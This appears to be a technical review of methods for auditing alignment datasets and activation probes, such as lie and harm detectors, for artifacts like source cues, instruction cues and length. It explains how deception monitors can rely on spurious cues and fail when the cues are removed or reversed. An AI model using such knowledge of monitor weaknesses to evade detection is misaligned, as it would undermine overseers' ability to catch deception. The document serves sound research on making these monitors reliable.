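# Partial-input and artifact baselines for auditing alignment datasets and activation probes

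## Alignment datasets, activation probes and artifacts

Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, and much of it relies on labelled text. Researchers collect answers marked honest or dishonest, requests marked harmful or harmless, and pairs of replies marked to show which one someone preferred. They use these datasets to train and test language models and to build small detectors that monitor a model while it runs.

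An *artifact* is a feature of the data that predicts the label but is not part of what the label should measure. For example, if every dishonest answer in a collection is longer than every honest one, length is an artifact. A detector that only counts words will score perfectly on that collection but be useless on data where length is unrelated to honesty.

A *partial-input baseline* is a classifier used to find artifacts. It is trained and tested on only part of each example, such as the answer without the question. If it still predicts the label, that part contains a cue that makes the intended task unnecessary. The method comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) found that a classifier could often label a pair after reading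 only one of its sentences. Alignment datasets and the detectors trained on them look rather different from those in NLI.

### What there is to audit

An item in an honesty dataset is typically a question, an answer and a label. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, asked three language models whether the 1969 Moon landing took place on a film set. When instructed to be a helpful assistant, a model answered that the landing was real, which counts as honest. When instructed to be a staunch conspiracy theorist, it answered that the government had faked the landing in Hollywood, which counts as a lie. Harmfulness datasets label requests instead. In the collection Fomin (2026) assembled for *When Benchmarks Lie*, a request for ways to get and use firearms illegally is labeled malicious, and a question about the difference between hardwood and softwood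 is labeled benign.

A *preference pair* consists of two responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. For example, the prompt might ask how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt, with a chosen response that explains what to do and a rejected response that recommends buying a new shirt. Bai and colleagues, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), had crowdworkers talk with language models and pick the more helpful response at each step. Developers then train a model to favour responses like the chosen ones. The labels in a preference pair are relative, so a mediocre response can be chosen if the other response is worse.

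A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which produces a long vector of numbers for every token. These vectors are the model's activations, and an *activation probe* is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on them. Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) to study what a neural network's middle layers contain. Developers now also use probes as monitors, mainly because they require little extra computation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that the model computes its activations anyway, so the only added computation is running the probe. Their findings informed probes that Google has deployed in its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

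### Training a linear probe

Take the firearms request. The researcher runs it through the model, picks one layer and one token, and copies out the vector h at that spot. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, h has 4,096 entries. That vector with the label 1, for malicious, is one training example. The hardwood question supplies another vector, with the label 0. Given enough of these, the researcher fits

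p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w is a list of weights as long as h, w·h multiplies matching entries and adds up the products, and b is a single number. The sigmoid squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, so that p reads as the probability that the label is 1. Fitting means choosing w and b to minimise the cross-entropy loss,

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

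summed over the training examples with their labels y. The language model itself does not change. In use, an operator sets a threshold and flags any text for which p exceeds it.

Researchers differ on which token's activations to use. Fomin uses the last token of the user's message. For their own probe, von Klinski and colleagues prefer the token that closes the model's turn, because it is identical in every example. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, also try averaging over the whole text.

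Fitting a probe this way favours any direction along which the two groups of activation vectors differ, whether or not the difference has to do with harm or honesty. The vectors also carry other information, such as the topic, the format and earlier instructions in the conversation. Von Klinski and colleagues compared eight earlier linear probes for truth, lies and deception, and found that the probes differed most in the make-up of their training data. Auditing a probe therefore largely means auditing the text it was trained on.

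### Where the text comes from

The easiest way to get text for training a probe is to script it. A researcher fills in a template to get true and false statements ("Lima is in Peru", "Lima is in Norway") and runs them through the model. This is *off-policy* text, meaning that a person, a script or another model wrote it. *On-policy* text is generated by the probed model itself. Scripts allow tight control, and researchers often use them to write *contrast pairs*, two examples that differ in the target property and ideally in nothing else. Other differences are hard to remove. True statements are often also more probable, as von Klinski and colleagues note, so a probe trained on such pairs may end up measuring how expected the text is. One probe in their comparison, by MacDiarmid and colleagues, uses a single pair: the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answers yes and no. With so little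 data, researchers can't separate the target property from the words "yes" and "no".

Prompting gets the model to produce its own lies. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) took trivia questions that a model could answer correctly and ran each one twice, once with an instruction to encourage honesty and once with one to encourage lying, using 64 instructions of each kind. The answers are on-policy, but the instruction can reveal the label. The Moon-landing data have this flaw in their basic form, as von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge. Every false answer follows a persona instruction and every true one follows the helpful-assistant instruction, so a classifier could label the whole set from the instructions alone. Restricting the probe to the answer's tokens doesn't help much, since the vector at each token depends on the text before it, including the instruction.

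Harmfulness datasets are usually built by merging public datasets. Of the 17 datasets in Fomin's evaluation, six contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones, so in those eleven the source dataset determines the label. A *source cue* is a feature that reveals which dataset, author or model an example came from. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reproduced a common set-up that is even more vulnerable to source cues, because it pairs one malicious dataset with one benign dataset.

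Source cues can be strong even in ordinary-looking text. In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, Suh and Chang (2026) trained classifiers to identify which collection a chatbot conversation came from, using only the user's messages, after deleting obvious giveaways such as redaction tags. With seven collections, where chance is 14%, the classifier was right 53% of the time. With three collections, where chance is 33.3%, it reached 72.5%, while a classifier given only the number of turns and words reached 38.8%, so a check on length alone would have missed most of the source cues.

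Preference labels can coincide with which model wrote each response. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the UltraFeedback dataset samples four of 17 models for each prompt, and that Intel's orca_dpo_pairs takes its chosen responses from GPT-4 and its rejected ones from LLaMA-13B, a much weaker model. In the Intel data, identifying the author is therefore enough to predict the label. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a classifier identified which of five chatbots wrote a response with 97.1% accuracy. Shuffling the words barely reduced its accuracy, so much of the cue lies in word choice. When all the text came from one model and only the sampling method varied, accuracy at telling two methods apart stayed below 60%, where chance is 50%. Drawing both responses from one model therefore removes most of the author cue, though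 length or tone may still differ.

*Tulu 3* (2024) describes a mixed case, in which the preference data include pairs with one "on-policy" response, written by the model in training, and one from an outside model. Either response can win, so the label depends less on which model wrote the response, but the two are still correlated if the outside models win most of the time. Generated examples can have a similar effect in probe data. Tyagi and Heimersheim started with between one and ten real spam emails and had GPT-4o-mini write more. Adding a modest number helped about as much as doubling the number of real examples. At ten or twenty times the original number, the probes got worse, and Tyagi and Heimersheim suspect that the probes had begun to fit the style of the generated text.

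### Reading the scores

Most results on probes are reported as an *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A perfect ranking gives 1, chance gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the classifier tends to score negatives above positives. For example, if three lies score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three honest answers score 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, the lie scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78.

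Someone running a monitor needs to know its *recall at a fixed false-positive rate*, which is the share of positives it catches when the threshold allows false alarms on only a given share of negatives, commonly 1%. In the example above, a threshold that allows no false alarms must be 0.8 or higher, and it catches one lie in three. A 1% rate still means 10,000 false alarms per million harmless messages. Recall also depends on how the threshold is set. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues reported 95–99% recall at a 1% false-positive rate for Apollo Research's deception probe, but Cooney and colleagues got 73.2% after correcting the threshold code.

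Both measures depend on where the test examples come from. For an *in-distribution* test, researchers split a collection at random, train on one part and test on the other, so an artifact in the training part will normally also be in the test part. An *out-of-distribution* test uses examples that differ systematically from the training data. One version is the *leave-one-dataset-out test*, in which researchers train on all source datasets but one, test on the one left out, and repeat for each dataset. Fomin's probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 in-distribution and 0.912 with whole datasets left out. A drop like that can mean that the probe relied on source cues, but it can also mean that the new dataset contains a kind of attack missing from the training data.

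### Cue present, cue used, failure without the cue

People easily conflate three claims: that a dataset contains a cue, that a given classifier uses the cue, and that the classifier fails when the cue is absent. Each claim requires different evidence.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners, so position was a cue to the label. The pictures alone are enough to establish that, but the network could still have been using shape. When the researchers moved the shapes around, its performance fell to chance, which showed that it had relied on position. They also cite a pneumonia detector for X-rays that had learned to recognise the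 hospital, partly from a metal token on the scans. This source cue helped it do well because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others.

For a linear probe, a little algebra shows how the claims come apart. Suppose that each example has the vector h = t·u + c·v plus noise. Here t is +1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one, c is +1 or −1 for the cue, and u and v are perpendicular directions. In the training data t and c always agree. If the noise is the same in every direction, the best w points along u + v, and the score is proportional to |u|²t + |v|²c, apart from noise. The probe uses the cue. Whether it fails without the cue is a further matter:

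- With the cue gone (c = 0), |u|²t remains. The probe gets worse, but it may still be good enough.
- With the cue reversed (c = −t), the score becomes (|u|² − |v|²)t. The ranking runs backwards whenever the activations encode the cue more strongly than the truth.

Probes differ in how much they depend on dataset cues. On the persona data, with the instruction cue in place, von Klinski and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.901 for a probe by Cooney and colleagues and 0.906 for one by Cundy and Gleave. They then removed the cue by placing both true and false answers after the same persona instruction. The Cundy and Gleave probe scored 0.901 and the Cooney probe 0.328, a difference that could not have been predicted from the original scores. However, after a persona instruction the true answer is also less probable than the false one and disobeys the instruction, which may be why the Cooney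 probe scored below chance rather than at chance.

NLI researchers also found that a cue can be present in the data without a model using it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) titled their paper *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, and *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) later reported that whether models ignore context depends on the task and the dataset. In alignment data, the cue may be in a system prompt, the choice of source datasets or a particular model's writing habits, and the classifier may work on activations instead of words. Can diagnostics built for NLI find these cues?

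## How partial-input baselines work and what their scores show

The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) holds about 570,000 sentence pairs. The first sentence in each pair, the *premise*, is a photo caption. For every caption, a crowdworker wrote three *hypotheses*: one that had to be true (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that could not be true (contradiction). One caption described a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis was that at least three people were on the dock, the neutral one was that the woman sold the sticks to help provide for her family, and the contradiction was that she was not taking money for any of the sticks. Labelling a pair should require comparing its two sentences, and a *hypothesis-only baseline* tests this by hiding the premise.

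### The procedure

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, break the method into four steps. The auditor chooses which part of the input to keep, removes the rest from every training and test example, trains a classifier from scratch on the reduced training set, and scores it on the reduced test set. Retraining is necessary because a model trained on full premise-hypothesis pairs has had no training on blank premises, so it could misclassify an example even when the hypothesis alone reveals the label.

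Hiding part of an input can leave traces of it. Suh and Chang hid the chatbot's side of a conversation by replacing each reply with the same placeholder, so their classifier could still count the turns. That is fine if the auditor wants to include the turn structure in the test, but the resulting score doesn't measure the user's words alone.

A simple classifier is often enough for a partial-input baseline. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used fastText, an off-the-shelf program that treats a text as a collection of words and two-word sequences. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test items correctly from the hypothesis alone. Poliak and colleagues trained a neural network that reached 69.0%, and Feng and colleagues reached 70.1% with BERT, a much larger pretrained language model. Since the bigger models gained so little,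 most of the cue they found is probably in individual words and short phrases.

When splitting the data into training and test sets, the auditor keeps related items in the same set. Suppose an honesty dataset contains five paraphrases of the same false answer. A random split will put some of them in the training set and some in the test set, and the classifier can then score well by remembering that answer.

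Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, audited benchmarks of questions about images and videos by withholding the images and videos. On VSI-Bench, which asks about objects and distances in filmed rooms, a classifier using text features and answer statistics scored 43.0 with a random split and 38.8 when all questions about a room stayed together. Guessing from the answer frequencies for each type of question scores 34.0, so the random split almost doubled the apparent advantage over guessing, from 4.8 points to 9.0. On another benchmark, CV-Bench, grouping changed the score by less than half a point, so Brown and colleagues recommend reporting both versions.

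Finally, a partial-input score has to be compared with a baseline, usually the *majority-class baseline*, which gives every item the most common label. SNLI's three labels are almost equally common, so this baseline gets only 34.3% accuracy. On Add-One RTE, a smaller NLI dataset about adjectives, it gets 85.3%, so 85% accuracy there is no evidence that a classifier has learned anything useful from the partial input.

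### Cues in the NLI datasets

Gururangan and colleagues' 67.0% accuracy on SNLI is nearly double the majority rate. They also tested MultiNLI, a successor to SNLI with premises from fiction, letters, telephone calls and other genres. Their fastText classifier reached 53.9% on genres seen in training and 52.3% on unseen ones, against majority rates of about 35%.

The cues came from shortcuts that crowdworkers took to write sentences quickly. To contradict a caption, workers often wrote that nobody was there or that the person was sleeping, which rules out almost any activity. The word "cat" also signals contradiction, probably because so many of the photos show dogs. For entailments, workers replaced specific words with general ones such as "animal" and "outdoors", and for neutral hypotheses they added a reason or a detail that the caption doesn't mention. Length is also a cue, since half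 of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. Gururangan and colleagues traced some of these habits to the workers' instructions, which included a worked example where two dogs became "animals outdoors" and puppies ran "to catch a stick".

Poliak and colleagues ran a hypothesis-only classifier on ten datasets, and it beat the majority-class baseline on six. The cues varied by dataset. In FrameNet Plus, a program had made the hypotheses by replacing one word of the premise with a supposed paraphrase, and bad replacements often produced ungrammatical sentences. They read 100 FrameNet Plus hypotheses that the classifier had labelled correctly, 50 as entailed and 50 as not entailed, and found that 88% of the entailed hypotheses were grammatical, compared with 20% of the others.

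On a dataset about semantic roles, the classifier scored 86.6%. The best published system, which also had the premise, scored 80.6%, and always guessing the majority class scores 65.4%. The hypotheses included "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient", which anyone can judge without context. Poliak and colleagues point out that using such background knowledge is not strictly wrong. These items fail to test what an NLI dataset should test, whereas the grammar cue is a defect in how someone made the data.

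On four datasets, the classifier did no better than always guessing the majority class. This may be because it had too little data to learn from, rather than because the datasets are clean. All four have about 10,000 items or fewer, while the other six have at least 25,000.

Having a language model write the examples, as alignment researchers now often do, doesn't solve the problem. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral the instructions that SNLI's crowdworkers had received. Hypothesis-only classifiers based on BERT labelled the resulting data with 86–96% accuracy, compared with 72% on the human-written hypotheses for the same captions. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions. A classifier trained on the human hypotheses was 88% accurate on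 GPT-4's, which suggests that GPT-4 used many of the same shortcuts as the crowdworkers, but more consistently.

### Testing one feature at a time

A baseline's accuracy doesn't tell the auditor which words are responsible. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, offer a test for single features. Take a dataset with two equally common labels. If a word is unrelated to the label, about half of the items that contain it should have each label. For a word that occurs in n items, a share p of which have a given label, the test statistic is

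z = (p − 0.5) / sqrt(0.25/n).

The denominator is the standard deviation of p when only chance is at work. If a word occurs in 400 prompts and 59% of them are malicious, the denominator is sqrt(0.25/400) = 0.025, and z = 0.09/0.025 = 3.6. Chance alone produces a z of 3.6 or higher about once in 6,300 tries.

That sounds decisive, but an auditor usually tests every word in the dataset. SNLI has 28,000 different words, and with that many tries chance would push four or five of them past 3.6. Gardner and colleagues therefore use a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level (here 0.01) by the number of tests. For 28,000 words this raises the bar to a z of about 5, and the word in the example fails. It would pass if the auditor had named about sixty features or fewer in advance, or if the same 59% held over about 760 prompts. (SNLI has three labels, so Gardner and colleagues replace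 0.5 with 1/3 and 0.25 with 1/3 × 2/3.)

A high z means that a correlation is unlikely to be due to chance, but even a weak correlation can have a high z if the word is common. The words with the highest z for SNLI's neutral class are "for" and "to". Weak correlations still seem to affect models. Gardner and colleagues gave single words to a model trained on SNLI and compared, for each label, the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. On average, the model's probability for the label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher with the high-z words. However, one-word inputs are unnatural, and the model may treat the same words differently in a sentence.

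Gathering more data in the same way doesn't remove such correlations. Gardner and colleagues model a biased writer as someone who starts from balanced examples but throws out a fraction r of those in which the word appears with the "wrong" label. All the examples with the favoured label survive, and a fraction 1 − r of the others do, so

p = 1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r).

A share of 59% corresponds to an r of about 0.31. The formula doesn't include the size of the dataset. As the dataset grows, p stays the same and z rises with the square root of n, so more words cross the significance threshold. Gardner and colleagues found far fewer significant words in a random quarter of SNLI than in the whole. Comparing two datasets by their number of significant words is therefore biased against the larger one.

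### Which correlations are artifacts

Gardner and colleagues go further and call every correlation between a single word and a label spurious. A competent reader would not judge a film review by the word "amazing" alone, because the word can also appear in a scathing review. They argue that a dataset meant to test understanding should therefore make each word uninformative about the label on its own.

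Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, responds with the example sentence "the pizza was amazing". If the reviewers like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" will correlate with positive reviews. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the review positive, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" doesn't. Reviewers who dislike pizza are also easier to imagine than reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult. The z-test can't distinguish between the two words. Eisenstein concludes that identifying the harmful correlations requires knowledge of the task as well as counts.

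Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, make a similar distinction. A model should ignore a director's name when classifying a film review as positive or negative, because the name is irrelevant to the label. But it has to use a negation in an NLI hypothesis, because the label often depends on the negation, though never on it alone. When Joshi and colleagues removed this kind of necessary feature from a model's internal representations, its performance dropped significantly.

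A model can still fail to learn the task when the data is balanced so that no single word is informative. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives an example training set of four phrases, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so every z is zero. A model can still memorise the four phrases without learning what "not" does, and it will misclassify "not very good". An auditor could also balance pairs of words, then triples, and so on, but balancing every combination would leave nothing in the data for a model to learn.

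The disagreement is partly about purpose. Gardner and colleagues accept that a word like "amazing" is useful for classifying reviews accurately, but object to relying on it in a test of language understanding. Most detectors in alignment are closer to the review classifier. In a harmfulness dataset, the z-test may well flag "illegally", which is relevant to harm even though a question about the fine for parking illegally is innocent. It will also flag a stray double space at the start of every malicious prompt, which has nothing to do with harm. Someone who knows what the label should mean has to read the flagged features and decide which are relevant.

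### A score at chance does not clear a dataset

Suppose that a script writes an honesty dataset in which half of the questions use British spelling and half American. Honest answers keep the spelling of the question and dishonest answers switch to the other one:

| Question | Answer | Label |
|---|---|---|
| British | British | honest |
| British | American | dishonest |
| American | British | dishonest |
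| American | American | honest |

If all four rows are equally common, British and American answers are each honest half the time. The spelling therefore doesn't help a classifier given only the answers or only the questions. A classifier given both can score 100% by checking whether the spellings match. Logicians call this pattern exclusive or (XOR) because the label depends on whether the two spellings differ. A logistic regression given both spellings as separate features still ends up with weights of zero and a probability of 0.5 for every item, unless it also has a feature for whether they match.

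Feng and colleagues built a version of SNLI on this principle. They put one of three code words in each premise and one of another three in each hypothesis. Each of the nine combinations stood for one label, and each code word occurred with all three labels equally often. A model can therefore infer the label from the code words only if it sees both sentences.

Real datasets also contain cues that span both parts. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of SNLI's entailed hypotheses use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses. A hypothesis-only baseline can't detect this overlap.

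To look for more cues of this kind, Feng and colleagues gave BERT the hypothesis plus the last noun of the premise. Accuracy rose from 70.10% with the hypothesis alone to 74.6%, compared with 88.28% with the full premise. The 4.5-point gain equals 15% of the items the hypothesis-only model got wrong. In one of these items, the hypothesis was that a young boy was crying, and BERT correctly chose contradiction once the noun "camera" was added. The most similar training examples included two captions of children smiling at a camera, each paired with a hypothesis about crying.

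Feng and colleagues count this as an artifact because the extra noun looks useless to a human. But people do tend to smile for cameras, so some of the gain may come from ordinary guessing based on weak evidence. Either way, the hypothesis-only score did not reveal a shortcut that lets a model answer without using most of the premise.

A score at chance also shows only that the classifiers the auditor tried found no usable artifacts. SWAG, a dataset about completing short descriptions of events, uses wrong answers chosen to fool a set of partial-input and other simple classifiers. The first models given the full input scored 59%. BERT soon reached 86%, and Feng and colleagues suspect that the simple classifiers had missed some artifacts.

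A low partial-input score also doesn't show that models use the part of the input hidden from the baseline. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced a dataset written to be hard for existing systems, and hypothesis-only models did poorly on it. But on data from the second and third rounds of collection, a model that also saw the premise did hardly better. Reporting the full-input score next to the partial-input score makes such a small gap visible.

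### A high score does not show that a model ignores the context

When a partial-input baseline does well, the auditor still has to find out how. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four language models the answer options of multiple-choice tests without the questions. The models beat the majority-class baseline in 11 of 12 combinations of model and test. The highest score, 58.5%, was on HellaSwag. People wrote that test's right answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, so a difference in style is a likely cause of the high score.

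The models probably relied on more than style. Balepur and colleagues also had them guess the missing question from the options and then answer their own guess. They examined 43 science items where one model had guessed an answerable question and picked the right option. In 42% of these, the guess meant the same as the real question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) reports a similar mixture in the written reasoning of 12 newer models, which recalled facts and eliminated options but also used shallow tricks, such as picking the one item that doesn't belong in a kitchen.

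An auditor can partly separate prior knowledge from cues in the dataset by scoring a language model on the partial input before and after training it on that dataset. Brown and colleagues did this with a small model that never received the images. On VSI-Bench, its score rose from 24.7 to 42.7, so the questions and answers contain patterns that a model can learn. On MMMU, a benchmark of college-level problems, its score went from 34.2 to 33.6. GPT-4o, without any training on MMMU, answered 52.3% of the benchmark's multiple-choice questions with the images hidden. Many of those questions evidently don't need the image, more likely because of GPT-4o's general knowledge than because of a flaw in how the answers are distributed.

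Even when the baseline has found a real artifact, a model trained on full inputs may not depend on it. Gururangan and colleagues divided SNLI's test items into easy ones, which fastText had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and hard ones, which it had not. The best of three full-input models scored 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded from this large gap that such models rely heavily on artifacts. But fastText gets every hard item wrong by construction, so a model that gets 72.7% of them right must be using more than fastText's cues. The hard items may also be harder for other reasons.

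In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger tested more directly whether models use the premise. They took SNLI items that a hypothesis-only model or a bag-of-words model had labelled correctly, and rewrote each premise so that the correct label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. One original premise described a girl walking an ox in a green field, which contradicted the hypothesis that she was riding it in a desert. In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, which makes the hypothesis true. A model that relied on only the hypothesis would mostly keep its old answer and be wrong.

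They wrote 50 such items for each of the six possible changes of label. Another 300 items came from a related task, in which an additional sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. One author did the editing and the other labelled the results without knowing the intended answers, with substantial agreement. The model under test was RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, trained on the original data with its artifacts. Its accuracy on the edited items was:

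| Change of label | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| entailment to neutral | 76% |
| entailment to contradiction | 76% |
| neutral to entailment | 42% |
| neutral to contradiction | 78% |
| contradiction to entailment | 90% |
| contradiction to neutral | 78% |

On the related task, RoBERTa scored 75% and 76% in the two directions. It clearly used the premise in most cases. However, the paper's summary that accuracy was consistently above 70% omits the 42% result, and RoBERTa averaged 73% on the edited SNLI items, compared with 91% on ordinary SNLI test items. Some of that drop may be due to the old cues and some to the unusual scenes in the edited premises. A bag-of-words model trained on the same data, with access to both sentences, got only 16% of the edited SNLI items right, partly because the selection favoured items that such models had solved through the old wording.

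Srikanth and Rudinger call partial-input baselines "agnostic warning signs". A high score means that a model might be neglecting the context, but only a test on the model itself can show whether it is. With alignment data, an auditor can run such a test by editing the context. For example, the auditor can keep the answer "Lima", change the question from the capital of Peru to the capital of Chile, and check whether a truth detector's output changes.

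### What to hide in alignment data

An NLI item has two parts with fixed roles. Most alignment examples have more than two, but a prompt in a harmfulness dataset has only one. With a single part, the auditor can hide the wording and keep only features such as length, formatting and origin. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a widely used fake-news collection, does this with classifiers that receive only each article's metadata. Origin is an obvious feature to test in prompt-safety data, since Fomin identified a prompt's source dataset from Llama's activations with 96.6% accuracy, where chance is 5.6%.

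The table gives a starting point for four common kinds of example. An auditor should also run the reverse test, if one exists, by hiding the part that the table keeps, because of XOR patterns.

| Example | Hide | Train the classifier on | Keep on one side of the split | What a high score may mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-answer pair labelled true or false | The question | The answer | All answers to the same question, and paraphrases of an answer | The wording gives the label away, or the answer is a claim that a model can judge without the question |
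| Preference pair | The prompt | Both responses, in random order | All pairs that share a prompt | Length, tone or authorship predicts the choice, or one response is bad whatever the prompt was |
| Instructed-lying example | The question and the answer | The instruction to be honest or to lie | All examples that use the same wording of the instruction | The instruction reveals the label, and a probe on the answer may be picking it up from there |
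| Prompt-safety example | The wording of the request | Length, punctuation, formatting and source dataset | Near-duplicates, and all prompts built from one template | The label follows from how someone assembled the collection |

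## What a text classifier that matches a probe shows

To check whether an activation probe relies on artifacts, a researcher can train a second classifier on the text alone, using the same examples, labels and test items, and compare the scores. Suppose a probe for dishonesty gets an AUROC of 0.95 and a classifier that uses only word counts gets 0.94. The probe may in effect be counting words too, but the similar scores don't establish that. If the probe scored much higher than the classifier, that wouldn't establish that it detects dishonesty either.

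### An unlimited text classifier can't lose

A language model with fixed weights computes the same activations whenever it gets the same text, so the activations are a function of the text it has read so far: h = Φ(x). By a theorem called the data-processing inequality,

I(Φ(x); y) ≤ I(x; y).

Here I is mutual information, the average number of bits by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The activations can't carry more information about the label y than the text does. This is clear even without the theorem, because a text classifier of unlimited size could contain copies of the language model and the probe, run both, and return the probe's answer.

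So whenever a probe beats a text classifier, the text classifier was too limited in its features, training data or computing power to do as well. In *Conditional probing* (2021), Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues report that Pimentel and colleagues concluded from this argument in 2020 that probing is not meaningful. Hewitt and colleagues disagree, and give an encrypted document as a counterexample. It has the same mutual information with its topic as the readable version, since anyone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but the readable version is more useful. A language model likewise does useful work when it turns text into activations from which a simple classifier can tell the topic.

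### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure that takes the classifier's limits into account. Pick a family V of classifiers, such as all logistic regressions on word counts. The usable information in an input X about a label Y is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average log loss that any classifier in V can reach, where the log loss on an item is −log2 of the probability given to the correct label. H_V(Y) is the same loss for classifiers that get no input. The usable information is the difference, H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X), which equals ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible function. If V is limited, processing the text can increase the usable information, so the data-processing inequality no longer applies.

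Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, estimate V-usable information by training one model on the inputs and another on empty strings, then subtracting the first model's log loss on held-out items from the second's. The estimate is sensitive to overfitting. For all four models they tested, the estimate was lowest after ten passes through SNLI's training data, although accuracy had barely dropped from its peak. The models had begun to assign less probability to the correct labels before they made more errors. This sensitivity matters for probes, which often have thousands of weights and only a few hundred training examples.

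An auditor can use this measure to quantify how much of a dataset's usable information a suspected cue contains. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) found in *Data Checklist* that the tweets in a hate-speech dataset contained 0.649 bits of usable information about the label, and that a hand-picked set of offensive words alone contained 0.563 bits. They consider this only partly a flaw, since profanity is relevant to hate speech.

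### What activations add to a baseline

The usual way to compare a probe with a baseline is to subtract one score from the other. Hewitt and colleagues point out that this can hide what the activations contribute. For example, activations might encode part of speech only for ambiguous words such as "run", which can be a noun or a verb. Because most words aren't ambiguous, a probe on these activations would score worse than a baseline given only the word, even though the activations contain exactly the information the baseline lacks.

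Their alternative, *conditional probing*, gives the baseline's features B to both classifiers:

gain = score([B; h]) − score([B; 0]).

The zeros replace the activations. If the score is the negative log loss, the gain estimates the usable information that the activations add to B.

Take 1,000 held-out statements, half of them true. Without any input, the log loss is 1 bit. A word-count classifier gets 800 right and always gives its answer a probability of 0.8, so its loss is

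−(0.8 log2 0.8 + 0.2 log2 0.2) = 0.722 bits,

and the usable information is 0.278 bits. A probe has the same accuracy and the same confidence, so it also gets 0.278 bits, and subtracting the scores gives zero. What the probe adds depends on where it makes its mistakes:

- If it gives the same answer as the word counts on every statement, combining the two changes nothing. The gain is 0.
- If its mistakes are unrelated to those of the word counts, the two agree on 680 statements and are right on 640 of these. A combined classifier can give those answers a probability of 0.94, for a loss of 0.323 bits. On the other 320 it can only guess, for a loss of 1 bit. The average is 0.539 bits, and the gain is 0.722 − 0.539, or about 0.18 bits.

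Two noisy measurements of the same feature are better than one, so a positive gain isn't proof of a new feature. To allow for this, the auditor can add a second text classifier to the first and measure the gain.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports that many combinations of a probe and a text-reading model did better than either alone. The gain was less certain in *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), which predicted which families of physics questions would expose a model's sensitivity to misleading shortcuts. Adding activations to a predictor built from other evidence raised the AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, but with only 135 families, the 95% interval for the gain ran from −0.001 to 0.137.

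How large a gain can be also depends on how much the baseline leaves to explain. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, places each probe score between a floor, which is the best prediction from some simple part of the input, and a ceiling, which is the best prediction from all of it:

share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of simulated studies and probed them for a quantity needed in the calculation. On a different type of data, the share of variance that the probe explained fell from 0.64 to 0.40. But the ceiling, which is the most that could be explained from the data, also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. As a share of the distance from floor to ceiling, the probe's score was 0.78 before and 0.82 after. A probe that does worse on an unfamiliar dataset may therefore be doing as well as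 the text allows. With real text, however, the ceiling is only an estimate, and if the estimate is too low, the probe will seem better than it is.

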